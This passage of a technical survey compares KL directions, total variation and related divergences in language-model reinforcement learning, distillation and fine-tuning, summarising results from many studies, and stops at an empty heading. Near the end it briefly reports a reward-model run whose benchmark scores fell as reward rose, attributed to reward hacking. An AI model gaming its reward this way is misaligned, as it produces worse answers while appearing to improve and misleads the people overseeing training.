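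Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied a simpler setting in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, training a one-layer transformer to find paths through a graph of 100 nodes. Without a KL penalty, the variety of its paths kept falling even after it solved every training problem. Every correct path received a reward of 1 with no average subtracted, so each update reinforced whichever path the model had sampled, and paths sampled more often by chance could become increasingly likely. GRPO would give no reward signal at that stage because it subtracts the group's average reward. Adding a KL penalty preserved variety but reduced accuracy somewhat.

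### Weighting the two parts of KL separately

Reverse KL combines two quantities that developers may want to control independently:

KL(π‖π_ref) = −Σ π log π_ref − H(π).

The first part, the cross-entropy, is large when the policy writes things the reference finds unlikely. The second is the policy's entropy H, which the penalty rewards. An ordinary penalty gives both parts the weight β. Slocum and colleagues proposed separating them in 2025. With weight c on the cross-entropy and h on the entropy, the target becomes

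π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(c/h) exp(r(y)/h).

The weight h now controls how strongly rewards count, and the ratio c/h controls how much of the reference's preference among equally rewarded answers remains. This is equivalent to an ordinary penalty with β = c plus an entropy bonus of weight h − c. A ratio below 1 therefore makes the odds between correct answers more even, which no f-divergence does on its own.

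The drawback is that unlikely wrong answers also gain probability. Suppose the reference gives a probability of one half to one correct answer, with a reward of 1, and spreads the rest evenly over a million wrong answers, each with a reward of 0. At h = 0.1, the ordinary target (c = h) gives the wrong answers a total probability of 0.005 per cent, while the target with c/h = ½ gives them 4.3 per cent. A language model has far more than a million possible wrong responses, so in practice the ratio would have to stay close to 1 or apply only to a restricted set of answers.

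### Forgetting under each direction

A model can also lose skills that its new training does not cover. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) analyses this with a model that has two behaviours, old and new. In the simplest case, the behaviours do not overlap and the model can already produce both perfectly, so training only has to set w, the old behaviour's share of the probability.

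Supervised fine-tuning on new examples alone minimises the forward KL from the new data, which here equals −log(1 − w). It falls from 0.69 at w = 0.5 to zero at w = 0, so the best solution abandons the old behaviour completely. For reverse KL, the authors use a target that gives the old behaviour a share a. The divergence is then

w log(w/a) + (1 − w) log[(1 − w)/(1 − a)],

which is lowest at w = a, and the old behaviour survives.

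This contrast reflects common practice, but it changes the target along with the direction, and it is the old behaviour's presence in the target that protects it. Forward KL to the same mixed target is also lowest at w = a. Reverse KL to a target with only the new behaviour would be infinite for any w above zero, so minimising it would also remove the old behaviour. The paper's own result on replay supports this reading. When old examples make up a share λ of the fine-tuning data, minimising forward KL gives w = λ.

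With reverse KL, by contrast, replay leaves the best solution unchanged. It guards against small batches that happen to contain no old behaviour, which would train the model as if only the new behaviour existed.

The analysis also covers an old behaviour that keeps its share but changes in quality. If the old and new behaviours are normal distributions with equal spread, reverse KL disturbs an already correct old behaviour only through its overlap with the new one. The disturbance shrinks exponentially with the square of the distance between the two.

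The target of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty mixes old and new behaviour only if β is large enough. With a small β, even a modest reward advantage for the new behaviour leaves the old one almost no probability. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find the same dependence in TTT-Discover, a recent training method that favours the highest rewards, where the old behaviour survives only if the KL anchor is strong.

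### Setting the mix of kinds of answer

Every penalty discussed so far compares probabilities of tokens or whole responses. A developer may care instead about a few kinds of answer, such as solutions in different languages. In *MaD-RL*, a study from Meta, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) directly measure the distance between distributions over those kinds.

For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers and a program sorts them into categories. P is a category's share of the group, and P* is its share in a target that the developer chooses. Each answer's reward depends on its category and comes from the slope of one of four distances. The table shows the rewards for a group of 16 answers in three situations: a category with a target of 20 per cent that appears once, one with the same target that appears ten times, and one with a target of zero that appears once.

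| Distance | Reward | Too rare | Too common | Unwanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the squared error | P* − P | 0.14 | −0.43 | −0.06 |
| Forward KL, KL(P*‖P) | P*/P − 1 | 2.20 | −0.68 | −1 |
| Reverse KL, KL(P‖P*) | log(P*/P) | 1.16 | −1.14 | −∞ |
| Jensen-Shannon | ½ log[(P* + P)/(2P)] | 0.37 | −0.21 | −0.35 |

Forward KL gives the largest bonus to a rare category, while reverse KL gives the largest penalty to an unwanted one. The researchers replace the zero in the target with a small positive number to keep the reverse KL penalty finite. Under squared error, the penalty for an unwanted category shrinks as the category becomes rarer, so training does little to eliminate it completely.

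Kulkarni and colleagues tested the rewards on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The model solved mathematics problems from the GSM8K and MATH data sets in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi or French, and programming problems from CodeContests in Python, C++, Java, Go or JavaScript. One target distribution was uniform over the five languages. The other, called peaked, excluded English and Chinese, or Python and C++, and divided the probability equally among the remaining three. The original model used English or Python almost exclusively, so supervised fine-tuning first made all five options likely enough to sample. Training on correctness alone then moved the model from a nearly even mix towards Chinese on GSM8K, Spanish on MATH and Python on CodeContests.

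All four rewards matched the uniform target closely in mathematics, but they differed in how closely they matched the peaked target, as the table shows. Fit is the median Jensen-Shannon divergence from the peaked target, so lower is better. The accuracy ranges cover all four rewards and both targets.

| Task | Fit, reverse KL | Fit, squared error | Accuracy, MaD-RL | Accuracy, correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
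| GSM8K | 0.0064 | 0.0218 | 80.2–84.0% | 86.7% |
| MATH | 0.0065 | 0.0291 | 38.1–45.4% | 46.7% |
| CodeContests | 0.0059 | 0.0949 | 31.7–35.2% | 37.9% |

Controlling the mix of languages lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 8.5 percentage points. Some loss is unavoidable when the target moves answers away from the model's strongest languages.

Reverse KL gave the best fit in five of the six combinations of task and target. In a separate test without a correctness reward, where the model only had to choose among five valid options such as the names of the oceans, forward KL fitted best on every measure. The study does not identify why the results differed, but one reason may be the scale of the rewards. The reward for correctness is 1, so a distance that produces larger rewards has more influence when the two rewards are added. Across the settings tested, the weight given to correctness changed the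 fit about as much as the choice of distance did.

But scale does not explain all of squared error's weakness. On CodeContests with the peaked target, raising squared error's weight from 10 to 45 per cent of the total reward improved the fit from 0.218 to 0.055, while reverse KL reached 0.010 at a weight of 10 per cent.

The fit scores pool 800 answers to 200 problems, so they show only that the overall mix of languages is right. A model could get that mix by always solving one problem in Hindi and another in French. The rewards do encourage a mix for every prompt, since they use the shares within each group.

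The method depends on sampling whichever distance is used. If a wanted category has fallen to 2 per cent of answers, a group of 16 will contain none of it 72 per cent of the time, and even forward KL's large bonus then cannot be applied. Some runs lost a wanted category this way. Replaying stored answers, as in d'Aliberti and colleagues' method, addresses this problem directly, but Kulkarni and colleagues did not combine the two.

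## How does the divergence act when a model copies a teacher?

In most training, a language model copies a teacher of some kind. In distillation, the teacher is a second model. In pretraining and SFT, the teacher is whatever process produced the training text, and the training software has only samples from it.

### Training on text as forward KL

Call the prompt and the tokens so far the context. Let π_T(j) be the probability that token j comes next in text of the kind the model trains on, and let π(j) be the student's probability. The average loss, in pretraining or SFT, is the entropy of the text plus the forward KL:

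−Σ π_T(j) log π(j) = H(π_T) + KL(π_T‖π).

SFT on teacher-written answers is thus a sampled version of forward-KL distillation. Training with reverse KL requires more than the teacher's text, because it uses the teacher's probabilities for the tokens to which the student assigns high probability.

### Who writes the text, and how to compare the models

When a model copies an explicit teacher, the developer separately chooses whose text supplies the contexts and which divergence compares the teacher's and student's next-token distributions in each context. Off-policy distillation uses the teacher's text, while on-policy distillation uses the student's, so that the student also gets corrections after its own mistakes.

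KL over whole responses averages over text from whichever distribution comes first, so forward KL requires the teacher's text and reverse KL requires the student's. A loss defined token by token can use either direction with either model's text. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) sets out all four combinations. Forward KL on the student's text, for example, corresponds to DAgger, an older imitation learning method in which an expert labels the situations that the learner gets into.

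Two papers of 2023 established on-policy distillation for language models. MiniLLM, by Gu and colleagues, minimised reverse KL over whole responses. Generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), by Agarwal and colleagues, separated the two choices. It mixes student and teacher text in any proportion, and it allows forward KL, reverse KL or a generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence between them. The last of these compares both models with the mixture m = λπ_T + (1 − λ)π:

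λ KL(π_T‖m) + (1 − λ) KL(π‖m).

At λ = ½ this is the ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence. After rescaling, it approaches forward KL as λ goes to 0 and reverse KL as λ goes to 1.

### Why forward KL raises entropy

Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, prove an exact relation for students trained with forward KL. At a stationary point, where small changes to the parameters no longer change the loss, the averages over contexts satisfy

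H(π) = H(π_T) + KL(π_T‖π).

The student's entropy exceeds the teacher's by exactly the divergence that training has failed to remove.

The proof considers what happens when the student becomes slightly more or less confident everywhere. A language model computes a score z_j, called a logit, for each token, and log π(j) = z_j − log Z, where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Rescaling the last layer multiplies every logit by 1 + ε. The loss then changes at the rate E_π[z] − E_{π_T}[z], the average logit of tokens drawn from the student minus that of tokens drawn from the teacher. At a stationary point this difference must average zero over contexts. Since log Z is the same for every token in a context, the average log-probabilities must match too:

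−E_π[log π] = −E_{π_T}[log π].

The left side is the student's entropy, and the right side is the training loss, which equals H(π_T) + KL(π_T‖π). For either source of text, the relation holds on average across contexts, provided the contexts stay fixed, but it can fail in a single context.

Suppose a clinic note about a cat and another about a dog both end with "The vet examined the", and a small student gives the same distribution after both. The table lists probabilities for "cat", "dog" and "animal". After the dog note, the teacher's probabilities for "cat" and "dog" are swapped.

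| Teacher after the cat note | Teacher's entropy | Best student, forward KL | Entropy | Best student, reverse KL | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.499, 0.001, 0.5) | 0.700 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | 1.040 | (0.041, 0.041, 0.918) | 0.341 |
| (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) | 1.030 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | 1.040 | (0.247, 0.247, 0.505) | 1.036 |

In the first row, the remaining forward KL is 0.340, which is exactly the gap between 0.700 and 1.040.

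### When reverse KL lowers entropy

The best student under forward KL is the average of the two teacher distributions. Under reverse KL, it is their geometric mean, rescaled to sum to 1. A geometric mean is small if either factor is small, so in the first row "cat" and "dog" get almost no probability. Most of the probability goes to "animal", which is acceptable after either note, and the student's entropy falls to half the teacher's.

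In the second row, the teacher gives substantial probability to all three words in both contexts, and reverse KL raises the student's entropy slightly. When the teacher's distribution is nearly flat, the cross-entropy term of reverse KL hardly depends on the student's distribution, so the term that favors higher student entropy dominates.

Zucchet and Linderman reproduced both cases with a student that has a single trainable layer and a vocabulary of 64 tokens. Forward KL always left the student with more entropy than the teacher, while reverse KL usually left it with less, except when there were too many contexts to fit or the teacher was too diffuse. Early in training, entropy varied smoothly across intermediate values of λ, but at convergence it dropped abruptly as λ rose. In their experiments with large models, reverse KL never raised average entropy above the teacher's.

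As with a penalty to a reference, the choice of divergence matters little when the two distributions nearly match on every token, but a small average KL does not guarantee that. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) derives the gradients for the logit of token j, where π is the student and π_T the teacher. The forward KL gradient is π(j) − π_T(j), and the reverse KL gradient is π(j)[log(π(j)/π_T(j)) − KL(π‖π_T)]. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.01, the student gives it 0.0001, and one other token takes the rest. Forward KL is then 0.036 nats and reverse KL 0.009. Minimizing either one raises the rare token's logit, but the forward KL gradient is about 21 times as large.

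### Entropy in large models

Zucchet and Linderman checked the entropy relation on two families of open models, OLMo 2 (1 to 32 billion parameters) and Pythia (70 million to 12 billion). Each model's average entropy almost equaled its average loss on the data it had last trained on, even though developers usually stop pretraining before it converges. Larger models had lower loss and correspondingly lower entropy. After SFT, the OLMo 2 models satisfied the relation on the fine-tuning data but no longer on the pretraining data.

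Entropy fell during SFT even though SFT minimises forward KL. This is consistent with the theory because the theory compares the student with its teacher, not with its own earlier state, and fine-tuning data have low entropy. However, a match between loss and entropy can't show how much of a model's uncertainty is excess, because nobody knows the entropy of the text itself.

For reasoning, they distilled Qwen3 instruct models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters into Qwen3-0.6B-Base on mathematics problems. With each teacher, they trained the student on either its own text or the teacher's, using either forward or reverse KL, which gave twelve runs with one seed each. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, for every teacher and both sources of text. Training on the student's own text gave higher entropy than training on the teacher's, but the choice of divergence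 had two to three times as large an effect. The low entropy of on-policy distillation therefore comes from reverse KL, which developers usually pair with it.

Forward KL's apparent disadvantage was partly due to the temperature used to sample answers at test time. At temperature 1, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged, forward KL lowered accuracy on MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, and reverse KL raised it slightly. At temperature 0.6, which favours likely tokens, all twelve students scored between 43.0 and 46.3 per cent, above the base model's 42.9.

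### When the teacher is the student with a hint

In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student with a hint in its prompt, such as a correct solution. The student doesn't see the hint, so it must give the same distribution whatever the hint is. The hint corresponds to the note in the clinic example. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) proves that the best student under forward KL is the average of the teacher's distributions across hints, and that the remaining loss is the mutual information between the next token and the hint. This loss is 0.34 nats in the first row of the clinic table.

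*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) analyses reverse KL when the teacher's hint is a sampled correct answer. Suppose A and B are the only correct answers, the model prefers A by 15 to 1, demonstrations appear in that proportion, and showing the teacher either answer multiplies its odds in favour of that answer by 4. By the paper's formula, the student that minimises reverse KL prefers A by 15 × 4^(15/16 − 1/16), or about 50 to 1. Averaging the teachers, as forward KL does, gives 34 to 1 if no other answers are possible. Rewarding both answers equally, with a KL penalty, would leave the odds at 15 to 1. In this example, self-distillation sharpens the distribution under either divergence, but more under reverse KL. If the teacher then copies the student, the next round starts from the sharper odds.

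Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through graphs with several valid routes. After self-distillation, the model did well on its first attempt but solved few new problems with further attempts, whereas after GRPO it kept improving with more attempts. The self-distilled model also failed completely on a test set with some routes removed, which required it to have learned alternatives.

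The choice of divergence can offset part of this loss. For stability, *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) adopted the Jensen-Shannon divergence and a slowly changing teacher. Zucchet and Linderman varied these settings while training Olmo 3 7B on chemistry questions. Entropy fell steadily as λ rose, and collapsed under reverse KL. It also collapsed when the teacher was always the current student, but not when the teacher was a moving average of the student's recent versions. When entropy did not collapse, the settings changed accuracy by only a few percentage points.

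In a smaller test, with Qwen3-0.6B on school mathematics, training with reverse KL at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ left the model worse than before training, while divergences closer to forward KL kept improving up to 3 × 10⁻⁵. Zucchet and Linderman point out that Shenfeld and colleagues report using reverse KL for self-distillation but use forward KL in their code, so published labels are not always a safe guide to which divergence works.

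### Comparing only the likeliest tokens

Storing probabilities for a whole vocabulary takes a lot of memory, so many programs compare only the k most likely tokens and leave out the rest, known as the tail. A common method rescales each model's retained probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens 0.6 and 0.3, with 0.1 in the tail, while the student gives them 0.4 and 0.2, with 0.4 in the tail. After rescaling, both models have ⅔ and ⅓, so the loss is zero even though the student's tail has four times as much probability as the teacher's.

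*The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) proves in general that a rescaled loss has no gradient in the directions that control the size of the tail. In its experiments, the student's tail drifted away from the teacher's, and adding the ordinary cross-entropy loss cut the gap to about a quarter. The practical effect was smaller than that of choosing a different teacher and student.

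*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) argues the opposite, that rescaling removes any incentive to move probability into the tail. The example above contradicts this, because shrinking both retained probabilities by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. But leaving out the rescaling can be worse. *ResOPD* (2026) shows that a truncated reverse KL sum without rescaling is lowest when the student puts about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of its probability in the tail, even if the teacher puts almost none there. This happens because the function u log u has its minimum at u = 1/e, which also lets DPO lower the probability of preferred responses.

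Another remedy treats the tail as one extra token, so the loss compares 0.1 with 0.4 in the example. This controls the tail's total probability but not which tokens it contains. In Zucchet and Linderman's chemistry runs, where the k tokens were selected using the student's probabilities, a smaller k raised entropy with the extra token but hardly changed it with rescaling. In their small simulation, this pattern reversed early in training when the tokens were selected using the teacher instead.

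A student with a less accurate tail can still perform better. *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that rescaling over the teacher's most likely tokens let the student's tail grow, while rescaling over the student's own did not, yet the teacher's tokens gave better benchmark scores. A likely explanation is that the student's top tokens may include few that have high probability under the teacher, so the loss can fall without bringing the two models closer.

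### Where other comparisons agree

Other studies from 2026 mostly agree that forward KL preserves more variety, but they disagree about accuracy. Zhao and colleagues distilled Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-0.6B-Base, using up to 128 or 4,096 tokens of each response. The table gives MATH500 results from distilling the 4B teacher on student-written text. Accuracy is the average over three attempts.

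| Tokens used | Divergence | Accuracy | Pass@3 | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | Forward KL | 34.3% | 55.6% | 3,876 |
| 128 | Reverse KL | 42.7% | 55.3% | 2,482 |
| 4,096 | Forward KL | 46.4% | 60.7% | 2,031 |
| 4,096 | Reverse KL | 47.4% | 60.0% | 8,189 |

Across all benchmarks, reverse KL raised average accuracy by 2.45 points but did not consistently improve pass@k. With 4,096 tokens, it drove entropy close to zero, and nearly every response ran to the limit of 8,192 tokens. Starting with short responses and lengthening them only while entropy stayed high raised reverse KL's accuracy from 47.4 to 61.4 per cent and cut the average length to 1,049 tokens. This 14-point gain is far larger than any difference between the two directions in the table.

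Piskorz and colleagues found the opposite ranking for accuracy. They distilled Llama-3.1-8B into a 1-billion-parameter model on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. Forward KL reached 71 to 73 per cent with either source of text and either learning rate, while reverse KL ranged from 35 to 72 per cent. They used learning rates 20 and 100 times Zhao and colleagues' rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Reverse KL worked only at low rates in Zucchet and Linderman's tests, so the higher rates may explain much of the disagreement, though the models and tasks also differed.

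Training on student-written text improved results by 10 to 15 per cent on a harder version of the arithmetic task, under both divergences. In another test, Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish. Students trained with reverse KL on their own text mostly kept writing in English, while students trained with the other three combinations of divergence and text source switched almost entirely to Spanish. Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. Scores on unrelated tasks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one.

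*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) adds forward KL to reverse KL at positions where the teacher is uncertain. After distillation from Qwen3-8B with reverse KL alone, 6.8 per cent of a 1.7B student's tokens had an entropy of at least 1 nat, compared with 18.5 per cent of the teacher's. The combined method reached a Pass@8 of 87.6 per cent on MATH500, compared with 84.8 for reverse KL alone and 85.0 for forward KL alone. A general entropy bonus produced about as much entropy but a Pass@8 of only 86.0, which suggests that it matters where a student is uncertain as well as how much.

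Jin and colleagues' method did not transfer well to general instructions. In *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how closely students' answers overlapped with reference answers. Jin and colleagues' method beat plain reverse KL for a GPT-2 student, but scored lower than reverse KL for TinyLLaMA (21.2 against 24.0) and Qwen3-0.6B (26.3 against 28.4). Li and colleagues' own method reweights the two terms of reverse KL, and it scored higher than the plain version for all three students. With weight w on fitting the teacher and 1 − w on entropy, the target becomes proportional to π_T^α, where α = w/(1 − w).

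They set w to 1 minus the teacher's entropy divided by its maximum, to imitate the teacher less strictly when it is uncertain. But with a vocabulary of 50,000, a teacher entropy of 1 nat gives an exponent α of about 9.8, which turns odds of 2 to 1 into roughly 900 to 1. The target is flatter than the teacher's distribution only when the teacher's entropy is above 5.4 nats, so the gain may come largely from a sharper target.

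In self-distillation for safety training, *EOPSA* (2026) reports better safety and reasoning with forward KL than with reverse KL or Jensen-Shannon. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026), also on self-distillation, finds that the direction of KL matters mainly on tasks outside the training domain. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports higher scores and entropy for forward KL than for reverse KL, but its reverse KL run differentiates the k3 estimate directly, which on average gives the gradient of forward KL. The paper therefore compares two ways of computing forward KL, one from the most likely tokens and the other from a single sampled token.

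The direction of the KL divergence also affects how well a student learns from later reinforcement learning. In one comparison by Zhao and colleagues, a student distilled with reverse KL fell from about 45 per cent to 36 on MATH500 during GRPO, while one distilled with forward KL rose from 40 to 45. Piskorz and colleagues also saw students distilled with reverse KL at the lower learning rate improve quickly and then collapse. But students distilled with reverse KL on the teacher's text at the higher rate were among the best in their study by the end, so the direction alone does not determine whether a student is a good starting point for reinforcement learning.

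## When does total variation help?

Forward KL penalises a model for every piece of training text it fails to cover, including typing errors and wrong answers. Total variation limits this penalty because it can never exceed 1. Suppose 3 per cent of a data set is junk and a model matches only the rest. Its total variation from the data is about 0.03, whether it gives the junk a probability of one in a million or zero. Its forward KL is 0.28 nats at one in a million and infinite at zero.

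The ceiling also makes total variation less useful when a model is far from its target. Two distributions that hardly overlap have a total variation close to 1, and moving them slightly closer together barely changes it, so it gives little guidance for training.

### As a loss on training text

Let p be the distribution of the data. Total variation equals one minus the overlap of the two distributions:

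TV(p, π) = 1 − Σ min(p(y), π(y)) = 1 − E_p[min(1, π(y)/p(y))].

For a text y sampled from the data, the gradient of total variation is −∇π(y)/p(y) if the model gives y less probability than the data do, and zero otherwise. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, this is the ordinary SFT gradient, −∇log π(y), multiplied by π(y)/p(y). If the model gives a text a thousandth of its probability under the data, the gradient is a thousandth of the SFT gradient. This reduces the effect of junk in the data, but it also weakens the training signal for anything the model has yet to learn.

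Ji, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance*, turned the idea into a practical loss called TaiLr. Nobody knows p(y) for real text, so they replaced total variation over whole texts with two upper bounds. The first adds up the total variation at each token. The second compares the model with a distribution that gives the observed token w a probability of 1, which makes the total variation 1 − π(w). This estimate is noisy when many continuations are plausible, so they mixed in some of the model's own distribution. The resulting loss is

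−[π(w) / (γ + (1 − γ)π(w))] log π(w),

where training treats the bracket as a fixed weight. Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary SFT, and setting it to 1 weights each token by its own probability.

The bounds also change which model is optimal. The average of 1 − π(w) is lowest when the model gives all the probability to the most likely token, whereas total variation itself is lowest when the model matches the data. Suppose two tokens follow a context 60 and 40 per cent of the time. TaiLr's optimum gives them 62 and 38 per cent at γ = 0.1, 80 and 20 at γ = 0.5, and 100 and 0 once γ passes two thirds. In practice, Ji and colleagues kept the weight above a floor, which restores some pressure to cover unlikely tokens.

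TaiLr was tested on a small translation model and on BART-base, an older language model. BLEU and ROUGE-L measure overlap with human references, and MAUVE measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing. Higher scores are better on all three.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary loss | TaiLr |
|---|---|---|---|
| German–English translation | BLEU | 34.27 | 35.05 |
| News summaries | ROUGE-L | 35.70 | 36.24 |
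| Stories | MAUVE | 56.42 | 64.64 |

The best γ was about 0.1 for translation but about 0.00001 for stories, where quality fell quickly as γ approached 1. With γ at 0.00001, a token with a probability of 0.0001 keeps 91 per cent of its usual weight. The largest gain in the table therefore came from a loss that differs from forward KL only on tokens to which the model assigns extremely low probability.

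Loss truncation, an earlier method, was also meant to reduce total variation. It discarded the training texts with the highest loss, including many long texts, because these tend to have high total losses. Ji and colleagues found that models trained this way generated stories averaging 384 tokens, compared with 511 for the ordinary loss.

### When the model already knows the material

Two years later, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) arrived at the γ = 1 version by another route. *On the Generalization of SFT* rewrites SFT as reinforcement learning in which a correct token receives a reward of 1/π, so the least likely tokens receive the most. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, cancels that factor by multiplying each token's loss by its probability. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on 100,000 mathematics problems raised its average score on five benchmarks from 21.3 to 37.2 per cent, while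 ordinary SFT raised it to 23.6. The test answers were sampled at temperature 1, which favours a sharper distribution, so part of the gain may come from sharpening alone.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (*Beyond Log Likelihood*, 2025) showed that the advantage of total variation depends on what the model knows before fine-tuning. They compared the losses −log π(w) and 1 − π(w) on mathematics, medical questions and puzzles about words drawn with text characters. In the table below, the second column gives the average probability of the training tokens before fine-tuning, and the last two give test scores in per cent.

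| Task and model | Initial probability | −log π | 1 − π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine, Llama-3.1-8B | about 0.5 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

The reversal comes from the gradients. If the model gives the observed token probability π, the gradient on that token's logit has magnitude 1 − π under log loss and π(1 − π) under total variation. At a probability of 0.01, these are 0.99 and 0.0099. Nearly every token in the puzzles has a probability about this low, and the model trained with total variation learned to solve none of them.

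In mathematics, the benefit seems to come from ignoring unlikely tokens rather than from total variation itself. An ordinary log loss that skipped every token with a probability below 0.2 scored 38.2 per cent, slightly higher than the 1 − π loss. Li and colleagues recommend that developers measure the average probability of the training tokens before choosing a loss.

### As a penalty to the reference

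With total variation as the penalty, training maximises E[r] − β TV(π, π_ref). Moving probability m from response y to the highest-reward response raises the expected reward by m times the gap between their rewards. It also raises total variation by m, which increases the penalty by βm. The move therefore improves the objective whenever the gap exceeds β. Moving the same probability to any other response would add the same penalty but less reward.

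At the optimum, therefore, if a response's reward is more than β below the best, all its probability moves to the best response. Any response with a smaller gap keeps its reference probability. The three responses used earlier have reference probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and rewards (0, 1, 2). At β = 1.5, the first response has a gap of 2, so its 0.6 moves to the third. The second has a gap of 1, so it keeps its 0.3, and the result is (0, 0.3, 0.7).

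| β | Optimal policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.5 |
| Between 1 and 2 | (0, 0.3, 0.7) | 1.7 |
| Below 1 | (0, 0, 1) | 2 |

In this example, the KL and chi-squared penalties could all be tuned to give an average reward of 1.06. Total variation can give that average only at exactly β = 2, where many policies tie. The rule also doesn't depend on the reference probability of the best response, so the penalty doesn't account for how rare a high-scoring exploit was.

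The penalty is even weaker over long responses, where total variation is close to its maximum after a few tokens change, as in the earlier ten-token example. Further changes then barely increase the penalty, which may be one reason total variation has had weak results as a penalty in RLHF.

### The bound behind trust regions

As a limit on update size, total variation has a firmer basis. Let μ be the policy that wrote a batch of responses, π the updated policy and J a policy's expected reward. The trainer estimates the improvement J(π) − J(μ) from the old responses by adding up the effect of changing each token on its own. Call this estimate L. It leaves out what happens when several tokens change together. Qi and colleagues prove two limits on the resulting error:

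J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L − 2ξT(T − 1)D²

J(π) − J(μ) ≥ L − 4ξS

Here ξ is the largest absolute reward, T is the maximum number of tokens, D is the largest total variation at any token and S is the expected sum of total variation over a response. The first bound adds up how far each change can disturb all later tokens, which produces the factor of T². The proof of the second bound instead uses the fact that the total variation of the rest of the response is at most 1, however much the rest changes. The second bound is therefore more useful for long responses.

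Neither bound justifies the thresholds that developers use. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a shift D of 0.01 at each of 1,000 tokens, the first bound subtracts about 200 and the second 40, even though the largest possible improvement is 2. Keeping the first error term below 0.1 would require a D of about 0.0002, but Qi and colleagues allow 0.15 or 0.2 in their experiments. The theory supports controlling total variation, but developers set the limit by trial and error.

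Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), extends the argument to KL in either direction. Qi and colleagues used a KL threshold of 0.05 nats in their experiments. Keeping KL within that limit guarantees a total variation of at most 0.158, close to their smaller threshold for total variation. Above 2 nats, the inequality is uninformative because its bound exceeds 1, the maximum possible total variation.

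### Why a clipped ratio is a poor substitute

PPO instead limits the sampled token's ratio π/μ, which is too strict for rare tokens and too loose for common ones. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, point out that limiting the token's change in probability to δ also clips the ratio, but to a window that extends δ/μ on either side of 1. This window is wide for rare tokens and narrow for common ones. The table shows how far a token's probability can move before each rule stops training from pushing it further from μ.

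| Old probability | Ratio between 0.8 and 1.28 | Change of at most 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0008 to 0.0013 | 0 to 0.151 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 to 0.128 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 to 0.64 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| 0.99 | 0.79 to 1 | 0.84 to 1 |

Models often sample low-probability tokens. In samples from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, 7.8 per cent of tokens had a probability of 0.01 or less. Qi and colleagues found that the tokens clipping blocked most often included many digits, mathematical symbols, and words such as "Wait" and "Since" that help to structure a chain of reasoning.

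The ratio π/μ is also a noisy measure. The variance of |π/μ − 1| is χ²(π‖μ) − (2TV)², which can be arbitrarily large. The absolute change in probability, |π − μ|, lies between 0 and 1, so its variance is at most ¼.

### Experiments with a divergence limit

Qi and colleagues' method, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), blocks an update only if it would push a token further from its old probability and the divergence at that position already exceeds the threshold. Computing the full divergence takes too much memory, so the simplest version treats the vocabulary as two outcomes, the sampled token w and everything else. Total variation then becomes |π(w) − μ(w)|. This estimate can miss large changes. In the earlier example where "cat" and "kitten" swapped probabilities, 0.6 of the probability moved, but the estimate is zero whenever the sampled word is "dog". A version that tracks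 the 20 most likely tokens would detect the swap, though the two versions performed similarly in training.

The first test used 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100 per cent. Methods with no limit collapsed, while DPPO came close. DPPO also collapsed when the researchers measured the divergence from probabilities recomputed by the training software instead of the probabilities from the software that generated the text.

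They then looked for the smallest restriction that prevented collapse. Blocking only the updates that cut a token's probability by 0.5 or more in a response with a below-average reward was enough, and these made up at most 0.5 per cent of all updates. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose to prevent collapse.

In five larger experiments on mathematics, with models of 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and ended with higher scores. This held whether DPPO limited KL or total variation, so the results support measuring the change in the distribution instead of clipping a ratio, but give little evidence about which divergence to use.

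DPPO also worked with a learned reward model. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct and compared its answers with a baseline's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended instructions. By step 150, its length-adjusted win rate had risen from 59.4 per cent to 77.1 with GRPO and 80.9 with DPPO. By step 450, DPPO's reward had climbed from 51 to 70, but its AlpacaEval scores had fallen, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking.

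### Refining the limit

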